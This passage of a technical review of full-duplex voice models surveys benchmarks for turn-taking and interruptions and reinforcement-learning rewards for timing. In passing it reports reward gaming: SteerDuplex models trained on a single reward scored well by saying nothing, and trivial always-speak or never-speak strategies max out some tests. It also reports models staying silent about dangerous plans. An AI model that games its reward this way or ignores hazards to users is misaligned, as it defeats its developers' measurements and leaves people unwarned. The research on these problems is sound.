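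The annotators also marked individual statements that were unsafe or false, but Wu and colleagues published no totals for these. Totals could have shown whether Moshi-Aligned still refuses the burglar after three requests.

### Later work on the same question

All of these results come from two versions of one model. Wu and colleagues explain that Moshi was, to their knowledge, the only openly available full-duplex speech-to-speech model at the time. The users' side of the training conversations was synthetic speech, as were the spoken versions of TriviaQA, Web Questions and XSTest, so the benchmark gains may be smaller for people with strong accents or noisy surroundings. The human study used real voices, but without the totals for unsafe and false statements, it cannot show whether the benchmark gains carried over.

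Arora and colleagues ran the closest test by another group, applying preference training to different models. On their turn-based model, training on preferences about content raised an LLM judge's average score from 6.18 to 6.33 out of 10. The share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2 to 7.1 per cent, so much of the benefit came from having fewer bad replies. This supports the general idea of training a spoken model on a text judge's preferences, but it does not show that conversations with users are a particularly good source, because these preference pairs came from telephone calls between people. Their comparison included the original Moshi but not Moshi-Aligned.

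Kyutai's own follow-up doesn't build on Moshi-Aligned either. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained the original Moshi with reinforcement learning, mainly to improve its timing. Two of the four researchers had also worked on aligning Moshi with user conversations, but the main results don't compare the new model with Moshi-Aligned. *M3-DuplexBench* also covers the original Moshi and the reinforcement-learning version but not Moshi-Aligned. None of these papers therefore shows which method produces the better conversational partner.

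In the follow-up, Ohashi and colleagues did not reward safety, but it still changed depending on the recordings they used. Training on Seamless Interaction, a collection of improvised and natural conversations, raised Moshi's score on a multi-turn safety task from 2.72 to 3.44. Training on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls, raised it only to 2.82 and lowered the score of Nvidia's PersonaPlex from 3.26 to 3.00. The researchers suggest that the casual, cooperative style of the calls may have overwritten some of PersonaPlex's caution. Kyutai repeats the warning about training data on the download page for the model, *moshika-rl-seamless*. If safety can shift this much as a side effect, it is less surprising that Moshi became safer after training on pairs that contrasted an answer with silence.

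The effect on timing is the least certain part of the original experiment. Wu and colleagues built tens of thousands of pairs to stop Moshi from interrupting users or leaving them without an answer, but they did not report how often it did these things before and after training. Replay length and the annotators' ratings of flow are only indirect evidence. *HiPLEX* (2026) shows that content scores can be misleading without such figures. One experimental version of PersonaPlex scored 4.488 for the quality of its replies, but it took over the conversation in 58.3 per cent of the clips that tested backchannels, compared with 1.8 per cent for the version the researchers chose.

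## How is conversational behaviour measured?

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) introduced four tests of when a voice model speaks, and several later benchmarks adapt them. In each test, researchers give the model a recording of a user and record everything it says. A speech recogniser marks when each of the model's words begins and ends, and a program calculates most of the scores from these times. Nobody has to listen to the output, so developers can repeat the tests after every change to a model.

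| Test | Clips | What the user does | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause handling | 353 | Pauses in the middle of a turn | Stay silent |
| Backchannels | 55 | Talks at length | At most say something like "mhm" |
| Turn-taking | 119 | Finishes a turn | Answer promptly |
| User interruption | 200 | Interrupts with something new | Respond to it |

The interruptions and 137 of the pauses are synthetic. The other clips come from recordings of people. The recorded pauses last between 0.4 and 1.0 seconds, like the half second before "What should I do?" in the phone example.

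For each clip, the program decides whether the model took over the conversation. Silence or a backchannel counts as 0 and any other speech counts as 1. The takeover rate is the average over all *N* clips:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{TO}_i$$

A sound counts as a backchannel if it lasts less than a second and contains fewer than two words. This rule is easy to apply but crude, because it classifies "Oh, really?" as a takeover but not a plain "yes" in answer to a question.

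Response delay is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the model's. Lin and colleagues average it only over clips in which the model took the turn, so a model can fail to answer most users and still have a short average delay. Freeze-Omni's average of 0.95 seconds in the turn-taking test covers only the 40 of 119 clips in which it answered.

Two of the tests have extra measures. For interruptions, GPT-4o rates the reply from 0 to 5. For backchannels, the program compares the model's timing with that of people who listened to the same speech and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it felt right. An average of 59 people responded to each clip. The score is 0 if the timing matches perfectly and 1 if it doesn't match at all. None of the four models tested came close to human timing. The best, Google's Gemini Live, scored 0.896.

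### Always speaking and never speaking

A model can get the best possible takeover rate on two of the four tests by behaving the same way whatever the user does. A model that starts talking in every clip has a rate of 100 per cent on all four, which is the best possible result for turn-taking and interruptions and the worst for pauses and backchannels. A model that never speaks has a rate of 0 on all four, which is the best result for pauses and backchannels and the worst for the other two.

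The table compares these imaginary models with three that Lin and colleagues tested. The pause figures are for the recorded clips.

| Model | Pauses (lower is better) | Backchannels (lower is better) | Turn-taking (higher is better) | Interruptions (higher is better) | Turn-taking minus pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always speaks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never speaks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
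| Moshi | 98.0% | 100% | 94.1% | 100% | −3.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 63.6% | 33.6% | 86.7% | −14.5 |
| Gemini Live | 31.0% | 9.1% | 65.5% | 89.1% | +34.5 |

The last column is the most informative, because a model can get a high value only by distinguishing finished turns from pauses. Moshi did slightly worse on this measure than the model that always speaks, and Freeze-Omni did much worse, because both took over more often during pauses than after finished turns.

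Lin and colleagues meant their measures to describe behaviour and did not define an overall score. OpenAI nevertheless reports that GPT-Live-1 beats GPT-Realtime-2.1, another of its voice models, by 30 percentage points on "Full Duplex Bench". OpenAI must have combined the tests in some way. The combined figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from waiting through pauses and how much from answering more readily.

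### Patience and slowness

*FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with synthetic users in six situations, including emergencies in which the model should interrupt. Its results show how hard it is for a model to reply promptly when the user finishes a turn and still wait when the user only pauses.

| Model | Takes finished turns | Average delay | Starts before the user has finished | Takes over in pauses |
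|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 99.5% | 0.70 s | 78.5% | 55.0% |
| Freeze-Omni | 100% | 1.15 s | 12.0% | 93.7% |
| VITA-1.5 | 100% | 4.88 s | 0% | 91.6% |
| Gemini | 100% | 1.74 s | 0% | 83.5% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because a model that takes turns aggressively also takes them when the user is only pausing. Moshi doesn't fit this well, since it was the most aggressive model in the table but took over in the fewest pauses.

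Two Japanese versions of Moshi illustrate the trade-off between answering finished turns and waiting through pauses. In *M3-DuplexBench*, one answered 84.0 per cent of finished turns but also took over in 69.1 per cent of pauses. The other took over in only 22.8 per cent of pauses but answered just 31.5 per cent of finished turns. A better model can partly avoid this trade-off. In English, PersonaPlex answered 89.2 per cent of finished turns and took over in 33.3 per cent of pauses.

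A model can also score well on pauses just by being slow. DuplexCascade, a cascade tested in the same benchmark, took over in only 0.3 per cent of pauses. But it needed 4.9 seconds on average to answer a finished turn, and the benchmark stops counting takeovers when the user resumes speaking, so most pauses were probably over before it could have started. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by extending the time limit by each model's average delay, which is why VITA-1.5 did badly on pauses in their test although it was just as slow as DuplexCascade.

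These differences in method can greatly change a model's score. Moshi took over in 98.0 per cent of recorded pauses in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, 55.0 per cent in *FLEXI* and 25.5 per cent in *M3-DuplexBench*. One reason is that *Full-Duplex-Bench* can count speech from before the pause, so a model that is already talking when the pause begins may be marked as taking over. Another is that *Full-Duplex-Bench* uses isolated clips, whereas *M3-DuplexBench* usually plays up to two minutes of the user's earlier speech first. When *M3-DuplexBench* left out the earlier conversation, Moshi's takeover rates for finished turns and pauses were only 2.5 points apart. When it supplied both sides of the original conversation, the gap was 54.0 points. Isolated clips can therefore make a model seem much less capable than it is in the middle of a conversation.

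Benchmarks also define backchannels differently, as Jiang and colleagues point out. *M3-DuplexBench* limits them to 0.8 seconds, regardless of the number of words. Takeover rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one benchmark, but not across benchmarks.

### What frontier models do at the right moment, and afterwards

A model may stop talking when the user interrupts but then ignore what the user said. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates each action in two steps. Fixed rules first check whether the model did the right thing at the right moment. If it did, GPT-5.4 checks whether its later behaviour was consistent with that action. The benchmark's 4,691 test cases cover eight actions in 24 kinds of situation, and 2,531 of the cases come from recordings of casual conversations, meetings, interviews and customer service.

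For four of the actions, every model receives the same recording. A fixed recording does not work for interruptions, because the user has to interrupt while the model is speaking, and the models speak at different times. For the other four actions, GPT-5.4 follows the model's transcript and decides once a second whether to play a prerecorded remark. Only the timing of the remark differs between models.

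This is a compromise between a fixed recording and a free conversation. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues went further and had an automated examiner hold a multi-turn conversation with the model. This is more realistic, but each model then has a different conversation, and *Instruct-FD* (2026) criticises the method for making results harder to reproduce.

Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, ten of which could also be used with the simulated user. The table gives the range for the four commercial models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1, Grok Voice and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime. The last column covers only cases where the model had already done the right thing at the right moment.

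| Action | Test | Right at the moment | Followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait while the user has the turn | Fixed recording | 89.3–99.8% | 74.3–95.7% |
| Ignore speech not meant for the model | Fixed recording | 68.5–98.5% | 73.8–81.3% |
| Take the turn | Fixed recording | 27.5–41.3% | 78.6–83.0% |
| Backchannel | Fixed recording | 0.2–3.8% | too few cases |
| Stop when interrupted | Simulated user | 100% | 96.7–100% |
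| Keep talking through a backchannel or background speech | Simulated user | 57.2–72.5% | 39.3–57.3% |
| Resume after an interruption | Simulated user | 77.7–97.0% | 78.6–90.3% |
| Interrupt to help or warn | Simulated user | 0–8.8% | too few cases |

All four models stopped every time a user interrupted, but they were much worse at continuing when they should. A reply counted as taking the turn only if it began within a set period, so the low scores for taking the turn can reflect late replies as well as missing ones. Across all 14 models, the success rate was 60.9 per cent when the situation allowed some time to think, but 8.0 per cent when the model could have predicted the end of the request and should have answered at once.

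The second score catches mistakes that a takeover rate would miss. If a user says "yeah, yeah" as a backchannel during a long explanation, the model should keep talking but finish quickly. The models kept talking in 85.4 per cent of such cases on average, but when they did, they shortened the explanation only 4.5 per cent of the time.

The follow-through results depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which judged the models' replies, wrote the synthetic conversations, helped to label the recordings and timed the simulated user's remarks. Twenty people checked a tenth of the test cases and agreed with 97.9 per cent of the labels for the expected action. This check supports the choice of test cases but does not show that GPT-5.4 judged the replies correctly.

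### Speaking up without being asked

The commercial models did worst when they should have backchannelled or interrupted. In *FLEXI*, Gemini likewise never interrupted a user in an emergency. But these tests don't separate a reason to speak from an opportunity to speak. If a user says something dangerous and then pauses, the model may respond only to the pause.

For *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 monologues of about 50 seconds and made ten versions of each that differed in a single utterance. This utterance could, for example, be neutral or contain a question to the model, a false claim or a dangerous plan. They shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds, except in versions that tested silence. They counted how often the model started to say at least four words within four seconds of the utterance.

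| Model | Neutral remark | Direct question | False claim | Hazard | 1.5 seconds of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

A direct question or a silence made PersonaPlex much more likely to speak. A hazard made only a small difference, and a false claim made no clear difference. The results hardly improved when the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt whenever they said something wrong or unsafe.

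A model that stays silent after a false claim may still have detected the error and come close to speaking. To test for this, Peng and colleagues measured the probability that the next token in the text stream was a word instead of padding. In the two seconds after a direct question, this probability rose by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it fell slightly in both, so neither model was close to speaking.

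Finally, the researchers left ten seconds of silence after the utterance so that the model could reply without interrupting. PersonaPlex almost always spoke, but it challenged or questioned only 15 per cent of the false claims and warned about only 7 per cent of the hazards. Moshi's figures were 14 and 4 per cent. Better timing alone would not solve this problem. If the user with the dead phone said she was going to prise out the battery with a kitchen knife, either model would probably continue the conversation without warning her.

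Peng and colleagues did not test how often people would speak up during the same monologues. People often leave small mistakes uncorrected, so the ideal rate of interruption for false claims is well below 100 per cent. Staying silent about an immediate danger is harder to defend. The study also tested only openly available models, although the *DuplexAct* results suggest that commercial ones rarely interrupt either.

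### What people prefer

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, its turn-based predecessor. OpenAI says the comparisons used matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes and covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. According to The Decoder, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7 per cent of cases, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini in 69.2 per cent.

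User comparisons provide evidence that timing statistics cannot. Over a conversation of several minutes, small annoyances can add up, and people can weigh a slightly late answer against a friendly voice or a useful reply. If the comparison was fair, it shows that most people preferred the new product to the old one.

The result does not show why people preferred GPT-Live to the older system. GPT-Live also had remastered voices and could pass difficult questions to GPT-5.5, so full-duplex timing may account for only part of the preference. The older system may also have been a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show how GPT-Live compares with a rival's product. People can prefer an answer that is pleasant but wrong, and ten minutes is too short to show whether they would still enjoy the assistant, or rely on it too much, after several months.

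OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of comparisons either. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on 75.7 per cent would be about 8 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. The lead over the old system would be clear in both cases, but the difference between the large and small versions might not be. OpenAI reports no direct comparison of the two.

### When the measures disagree

Timing statistics, AI judges and people can rank the same models differently. After an interruption in *Full-Duplex-Bench*, Moshi took the turn every time and replied in 0.26 seconds on average, the fastest of any model, but GPT-4o, the judge, rated its replies only 0.77 out of 5. Freeze-Omni took 1.41 seconds and received the highest rating, 3.62.

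Real conversations between people are a good way to check the measures. In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne built two French versions of *Full-Duplex-Bench* from recordings and scored the human replies as if a model had produced them. In the version based on informal telephone calls, people took 1.59 seconds to respond to an interruption, compared with 0.35 seconds for PersonaPlex. Lower is better on this measure, so PersonaPlex scored better than the people did.

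In the turn-taking test, the human takeover rate was only 77.3 per cent, even though the researchers had chosen clips in which the other person took the next turn within a second. The program probably counted some short replies as backchannels. If so, a model that always answered as these people did would fail almost a quarter of the test.

The AI judge also gave people surprisingly low marks. In the version based on hotel and tourist enquiries, it rated their replies to interruptions at 2.83 out of 5, and those of a simple French cascade at 3.47. There were only 38 clips and the margins of error overlap, so the cascade may not have been better. But the judge clearly did not score the human replies highly enough for them to serve as a standard to aim for.

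*M3-DuplexBench* offers one way to improve the timing measures. In addition to the average delay, it measures how far each of the model's delays is from the human delay at the same point in the conversation. On casual English conversations, the fastest model answered in 0.58 seconds on average and BayLing-Duplex in 1.67 seconds, but both models' delays differed from the human delays by about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds.

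Human judgments are also fallible, and they depend on what people are given to judge. The annotators who rated Moshi-Aligned, for example, had only transcripts. People who talk with a model can also judge its voice, but each has a different conversation, which makes the results harder to repeat. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked their measures to human preferences. Without that link, we don't know how many interruptions a user would tolerate to get an answer half a second sooner.

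### French and Japanese

Soltani and Boulianne conclude that most timing measures behave similarly in English and French, while ratings of content depend strongly on the language. PersonaPlex scored 4.70 out of 5 for its replies to English interruptions and 0.15 on each French version, which is unsurprising for a model built for English.

Its timing held up better, but not perfectly. It took over after 94.1 per cent of finished turns in English and about 80 per cent in French. It also took over during 30.0 per cent of pauses in English, 44.7 per cent in the French telephone calls and 22.7 per cent in the French enquiries. The two French pause rates differ more from each other than either does from the English rate, so the type of conversation may matter as much as the language.

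*M3-DuplexBench* includes English question-and-answer dialogues translated into Japanese. The better of the two Japanese versions of Moshi scored 11.8 out of 100 for correct answers, while the original Moshi scored 21.6 in English. The Japanese models were also worse at telling pauses from finished turns in casual conversation. But they had different training data from the English models, so the results for these particular models don't show how difficult Japanese is for full-duplex models in general.

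A developer can reuse a benchmark's design in another language, but has to measure the model's behaviour and users' preferences again. OpenAI says that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages, and it has not published separate preference results for them. The 75.7 per cent preference figure may therefore not apply to users who speak those languages.

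## How is a model rewarded for good timing?

Developers can also use timing scores like those in the benchmarks to train a model. In June 2026, Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex this way. PersonaPlex is NVIDIA's model based on Moshi, and it lets developers choose the voice and use a text prompt to set a role, such as a customer service agent.

### Why imitation is not enough

Moshi learned to converse by predicting the next token in recorded speech. Its predictions are scored one frame at a time in this training, and predictions that are good in every frame can still add up to bad timing. Suppose a user says "My phone won't turn on" and pauses for half a second before continuing. In each frame of the pause, the model gives a 5 per cent probability to starting a word and 95 per cent to staying silent. Silence is correct, so the loss is small. But the pause lasts about six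 frames, so the chance that the model cuts the user off is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. In a one-second pause it would be 46 per cent.

Imitation also gives no extra weight to the mistakes that matter. It penalizes a start one frame earlier than in the recording as much as an equally likely start in the middle of the user's sentence, although nobody would notice the first. The history always comes from the recording, so the model never has to recover from its own late start during training. Ohashi and colleagues blame this kind of training for long silences and badly timed turns.

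In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's own output over a whole stretch of conversation. These scores apply to the model's current mistakes, unlike the preference pairs of Wu and colleagues, which are fixed.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Ohashi and colleagues use GRPO, which compares several outputs for the same stretch of conversation. The model receives the same recording each time but produces different outputs, because it draws its tokens at random. A program gives each output a reward *r*, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

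$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. The table shows an invented group of four answers to "What should I do?". The reward is the negative of the delay in seconds. The average is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.68.

| Output | Delay | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 s | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.18 |
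| B | 0.6 s | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.59 |
| C | 1.2 s | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.29 |
| D | 2.0 s | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.47 |

Training then makes the tokens of A and B more likely and those of C and D less likely. C is only slightly slower than average, so it changes little, and in a slower group it would have had a positive advantage. For each token, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

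where *w* is the token's probability now divided by its probability when the model produced the output. The clip function keeps *w* between two limits. With ε at 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a token from A has become 1.2 times as likely, or once a token from D has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability. This stops a few lucky or unlucky outputs from changing the model too much. A separate penalty keeps it close to the original model.

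Kyutai applies GRPO to the text stream. Every token in an output shares the same advantage, so penalizing D's late start also makes the words of its answer less likely, even if they were good. Later methods therefore try to separate timing from content.

Another weakness of GRPO is that the model learns nothing when all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, even if they were all bad, because every advantage is then zero. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, calculate how often this happens. If a model stops for a certain interruption in 2 per cent of attempts, a group of 16, the size Kyutai used, has only a 28 per cent chance of containing both a success and a failure, so the model learns little from the interruptions it handles badly.

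### One rule for each behaviour

The training material comes from recorded conversations between people, with each speaker on a separate channel. Kyutai trained one version of each model on Fisher, the collection of telephone calls, and another on the 4,000 hours of Seamless Interaction. A voice activity detector extracted up to 2,000 short segments from Seamless Interaction for each of four behaviours, according to the download page by Ohashi and colleagues. The model takes the place of one speaker, and the recording supplies the other.

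*HiPLEX*, which builds on Kyutai's method, shows one way to find such segments automatically. If one person talks for at least five seconds and the other makes a sound of at most one second during that time, the sound marks an opportunity for a backchannel. However, this rule doesn't distinguish "mhm" from a brief failed attempt to interrupt.

Kyutai's rewards are also rules, applied to when the model spoke. The table gives the main rules in *HiPLEX*, with its settings for Moshi. *HiPLEX* bases its backchannel rule on Kyutai's and defines its own rules for the other three behaviours, which Kyutai also rewards.

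| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Waiting through a pause | −1 if the model speaks for at least 1 second, otherwise 0 |
| Taking the turn | *f(d)* if the model starts *d* seconds after the user finishes, −0.5 if it does not start |
| Backchannelling | F1, from 0 to 1 |
| Yielding to an interruption | Minus the seconds of speech over the user after the first 0.16 seconds, but never below −1 |

For turn-taking, the function is

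$$f(d) = e^{-d^2/1.28} + 0.3\,e^{-d/4}$$

An immediate answer gets a reward of 1.30, one after 0.4 seconds gets 1.15 and one after 3 seconds gets 0.14. The first term makes the reward much higher for prompt answers, while the second makes a late answer better than none. Only speech that lasts longer than a second counts as taking the turn, so a quick "yes" gets no reward here even if it answers the question.

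The backchannel score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of the model's backchannels within a second of one by the human listener. *FP* counts its backchannels at other times, plus any longer speech, and *FN* counts the listener's backchannels that the model missed. If the human listener said "mhm" three times and the model matches two of them but adds one elsewhere, it scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If it says "mhm" ten times and matches all three, it scores 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, and if it stays silent, it scores 0.

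*HiPLEX* adds nine more rules, such as a penalty for starting to speak before the user has finished. It standardises each reward separately within the group so a rule with large reward values does not outweigh the others.

None of these rules depends on what the model says. Ohashi and colleagues therefore transcribe its speech and have an LLM judge rate the content. In *HiPLEX*, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for relevance and coherence.

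*SteerDuplex (2026)* shows that models trained on a single reward could score well while saying nothing or failing to respond. Combining the rewards reduced the problem, but 4 of 96 test outputs were still empty.

### Kyutai's results

On the recorded clips of *Full-Duplex-Bench*, Ohashi and colleagues report improvements for both models. PersonaPlex trained on Seamless took over in 35.6 per cent of pauses, down from 44.4, and answered 97.5 per cent of finished turns, up from 95.8. These changes together suggest that the model had become better at telling pauses from finished turns. Its average delay fell from 0.22 to 0.09 seconds. Its backchannels more than doubled, from 0.046 to 0.112 per second, and their timing moved closer to that of human listeners.

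The size of the improvement on synthetic pauses depends on which figure is used for the original model. Ohashi and colleagues measured a takeover rate of 48.2 per cent before training and 35.0 per cent after it. But PersonaPlex's developers had reported 35.8 per cent for the original model, almost the same as the rate after training. Kyutai could not reproduce that figure and attributes it to a different voice prompt.

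For live conversations, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime played the user and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the transcripts. The table shows the scores for turn-taking.

| Conversation | Moshi before | Moshi, Fisher | Moshi, Seamless | PersonaPlex before | PersonaPlex, Fisher | PersonaPlex, Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.63 | 4.02 |
| User corrects earlier details | 3.25 | 3.96 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.84 | 4.50 |
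| User refers back to earlier items | 3.95 | 4.11 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.06 | 4.65 |
| User makes unsafe requests | 3.84 | 3.86 | 4.16 | 3.84 | 3.70 | 4.51 |

Fifteen of the 16 scores rose after training. The exception was PersonaPlex's score for unsafe requests, which fell after training on Fisher, although Ohashi and colleagues write that turn-taking improved on all four tasks for both models. Training on Seamless worked better than training on Fisher in nearly every case, and they suggest that Seamless's greater variety and more consistent dialogue structure helped.

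In these conversations, small noises from the tested model tended to make GPT-Realtime, the simulated user, stop speaking, so the researchers blocked the tested model's audio whenever GPT-Realtime was speaking. Unlike a person, the simulated user therefore never reacted when the model said "mhm" or talked over it.

Ohashi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the results for Moshi trained on Fisher.

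| Removed | Takes over in pauses | Delay after finished turns | Rating of replies to interruptions | Live turn-taking, everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 0.12 s | 3.58 | 3.40 |
| Pauses | 74% | 0.05 s | 3.66 | 3.14 |
| Turn-taking | 29% | 0.30 s | 3.28 | 3.41 |
| Backchannels | 47% | 0.22 s | 3.67 | 3.61 |
| LLM judge | 48% | 0.17 s | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| Earlier conversation before the segment | 49% | 0.09 s | 3.53 | 3.33 |

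Moshi learned to speak at every opportunity when trained without pauses, and became too cautious about speaking when trained without finished turns. Removing the judge did the most damage to both the replies and live turn-taking, so rewarding good content seems to help the conversation flow.

Without the backchannel reward, Moshi's backchannels were further from human timing, but it scored higher in live everyday conversations and gave better replies to interruptions. Rewarding human-like backchannels may therefore have made Moshi slightly worse at both.

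### What other researchers found

Two other groups have tested the versions that Kyutai released. The next table shows results from *HiPLEX* on *Full-Duplex-Bench*, before and after Kyutai's training on Seamless.

| Measure | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over in recorded pauses | 57.9% → 59.7% | 42.6% → 38.4% |
| Takes over in backchannel clips | 47.3% → 25.5% | 21.8% → 14.5% |
| Answers finished turns | 38.7% → 99.2% | 88.2% → 84.9% |
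| Responds to interruptions | 77.2% → 95.5% | 94.5% → 99.5% |
| Delay after interruptions | 0.85 s → 0.53 s | 0.71 s → 0.53 s |
| Rating of replies to interruptions | 3.77 → 3.98 | 2.69 → 3.43 |

Most measures improved here too, but neither model got better at both pauses and finished turns. On synthetic pauses, the trained Moshi took over every time, whereas Kyutai had reported a rate of 30.7 per cent. One likely reason is that Moshi tends to speak first, and the HiPLEX researchers started the user's speech immediately, so a greeting could count as taking over. Kyutai played three seconds of silence before each clip so that Moshi could finish its greeting, though real users can't be expected to wait that long.

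Hu and colleagues tested whether the models could tell an interruption from a backchannel. They waited until the model was answering, played a recorded remark such as "I'm busy, talk later" or "uh-huh", and checked whether it stopped within two seconds. After Kyutai's training, Moshi stopped for more interruptions (59.4 per cent, up from 47.2) but also for more backchannels (40.7 per cent, up from 27.1). PersonaPlex's rate of stopping for backchannels rose from 54.0 to 63.9 per cent.

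Hu and colleagues calculated d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes cases where it should stop from cases where it shouldn't, separately from how readily it stops overall. Training barely changed d′, which went from 0.53 to 0.47 for Moshi and from 1.44 to 1.39 for PersonaPlex. Both models became more likely to stop but no better at distinguishing when they should.

In another test, the user asked one question and then said nothing for 100 seconds. Both models talked more during the silence after training, which a user who had put the phone down would not want. Moshi's talking time rose from 13.4 seconds to 52.4, and PersonaPlex's rose from 1.4 to 40.9. In one conversation, PersonaPlex played both the user and the assistant.

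Hu and colleagues suspect that GRPO causes such behaviour by rewarding every decision in an output, including those that did not affect the result. They found the same problem when they trained another model, Lychee-FD, with GRPO: it talked for 45.8 seconds of the silence. When they rewarded only the decisions Lychee-FD made while it was already speaking, it stayed silent. This makes their explanation plausible for Kyutai's models, but they did not retrain those models.

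### The missing reward for carrying on

The poor results on backchannels may have a simpler cause. Kyutai rewards Moshi for four behaviours, which include saying "mhm" while the user talks but not continuing to talk when the user says "mhm". Stopping for every sound is therefore a reasonable strategy in the training segments about interruptions.

*Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models for Conversational Interactions* (2025), by Chen Chen, Ke Hu and colleagues, describes ORISE, an earlier method that used online reinforcement learning to balance stopping for interruptions against continuing through backchannels. Its rewards were also rules based on the timing of speech, but the team trained their own model, with 1.1 billion parameters to Moshi's 7 billion, and tested it on synthetic conversations. Kyutai's method covers more kinds of behaviour, adds a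 judge for content and works on two models that anyone can test. Ohashi and colleagues criticise earlier methods for rewarding only a limited set of behaviours, but their own method leaves out one behaviour that ORISE included.

*SteerDuplex* supports adding back the reward for continuing to speak. Before reinforcement learning, its model kept talking for 2.60 seconds after a user's backchannel. This fell to 1.10 seconds in a version trained without rewards for continuing, and rose to 3.20 seconds with the full method. The versions also differed in their data and training settings, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. One drawback of the longer answers was that the model more often finished them while the other side was already speaking.

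Hu and colleagues propose a more exact way to train this decision. Some models give an explicit probability of stopping, *p*, several times a second. The probability that the model stops at some point in the two seconds after the user's remark is then

$$S = 1 - \prod_k (1 - p_k)$$

This is the same calculation as for the half-second pause, so training doesn't require sampling 16 outputs and counting how many stop. Training minimises −log *S* after an interruption and −log(1 − *S*) after a backchannel. Even a case that the model almost always gets wrong now produces a strong signal.

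All four models that Hu and colleagues trained this way improved on both interruptions and backchannels. Lychee-FD, for example, stopped for 95.9 per cent of interruptions, up from 85.3, and for 12.8 per cent of backchannels, down from 50.5. None of their GRPO versions improved on both for more than one model. However, Hu and colleagues did not tune GRPO's settings, and GRPO training used far fewer different examples because it used 16 outputs for each. Their method can't be applied directly to Moshi, which has no explicit decision to stop.

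### Training a judge of timing

Each new behaviour needs another hand-written rule. Ohashi and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes difficult as the number of behaviours grows, and suggest learning the reward from data instead. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*. Their model takes audio from both sides of a conversation and generates one assessment of the content and another of the timing. It then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise, so a prompt but irrelevant answer scores 0, as does a good answer that cuts the user off.

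The researchers built the judge from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that understands audio. They first trained it to locate pauses, overlaps and other events in two-track recordings, then to imitate assessments that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made from transcripts and timestamps. Finally, they trained it using GRPO, with rewards for giving the correct score in the required format. Most of the data was synthetic speech, about 146 hours, with deliberately inserted errors. The researchers also collected 289 recordings of conversations with machines, which people labelled.

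The table shows how often each judge's score matched the correct label.

| Judge | Synthetic conversations | People talking to people | People talking to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-axis model | 98.5% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 66.0% | 61.4% |

The result for synthetic conversations is weak evidence about real ones, because the judge was trained on similar material. On conversations between people, GPT-4o was right more often than the judge. Its F1, which here weights good and bad conversations equally, was slightly lower, so it may have rated too many conversations as good.

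In the most relevant test, conversations with machines, the dual-axis model matched human judgments about three quarters of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 44 conversations, in which case the model would have judged only four more correctly than GPT-4o. Errors in almost a quarter of cases are also a problem for a reward, since a model in training may learn to produce bad outputs that are mistakenly rewarded.

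A score of 0 or 1 is easier to label, because people agree more readily on whether a conversation is acceptable than on a score on a fine scale. But it suits GRPO less well, because an answer that comes slightly too late and one that never comes can both score 0. A whole group of answers can then get equal scores and give no training signal. A rule based on the delay would still rank them. A developer could combine the two, using rules for delays and the learned judge for cases where timing depends on meaning.

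### Do users want a machine to talk like a person?

Kyutai's 2026 method learns timing from recordings of people talking to each other rather than to Moshi. This helps because a recording of a good listener shows when to say "mhm", while a recording of Moshi mostly shows its mistakes. But the method assumes that users want a voice assistant to behave like the people in these recordings.

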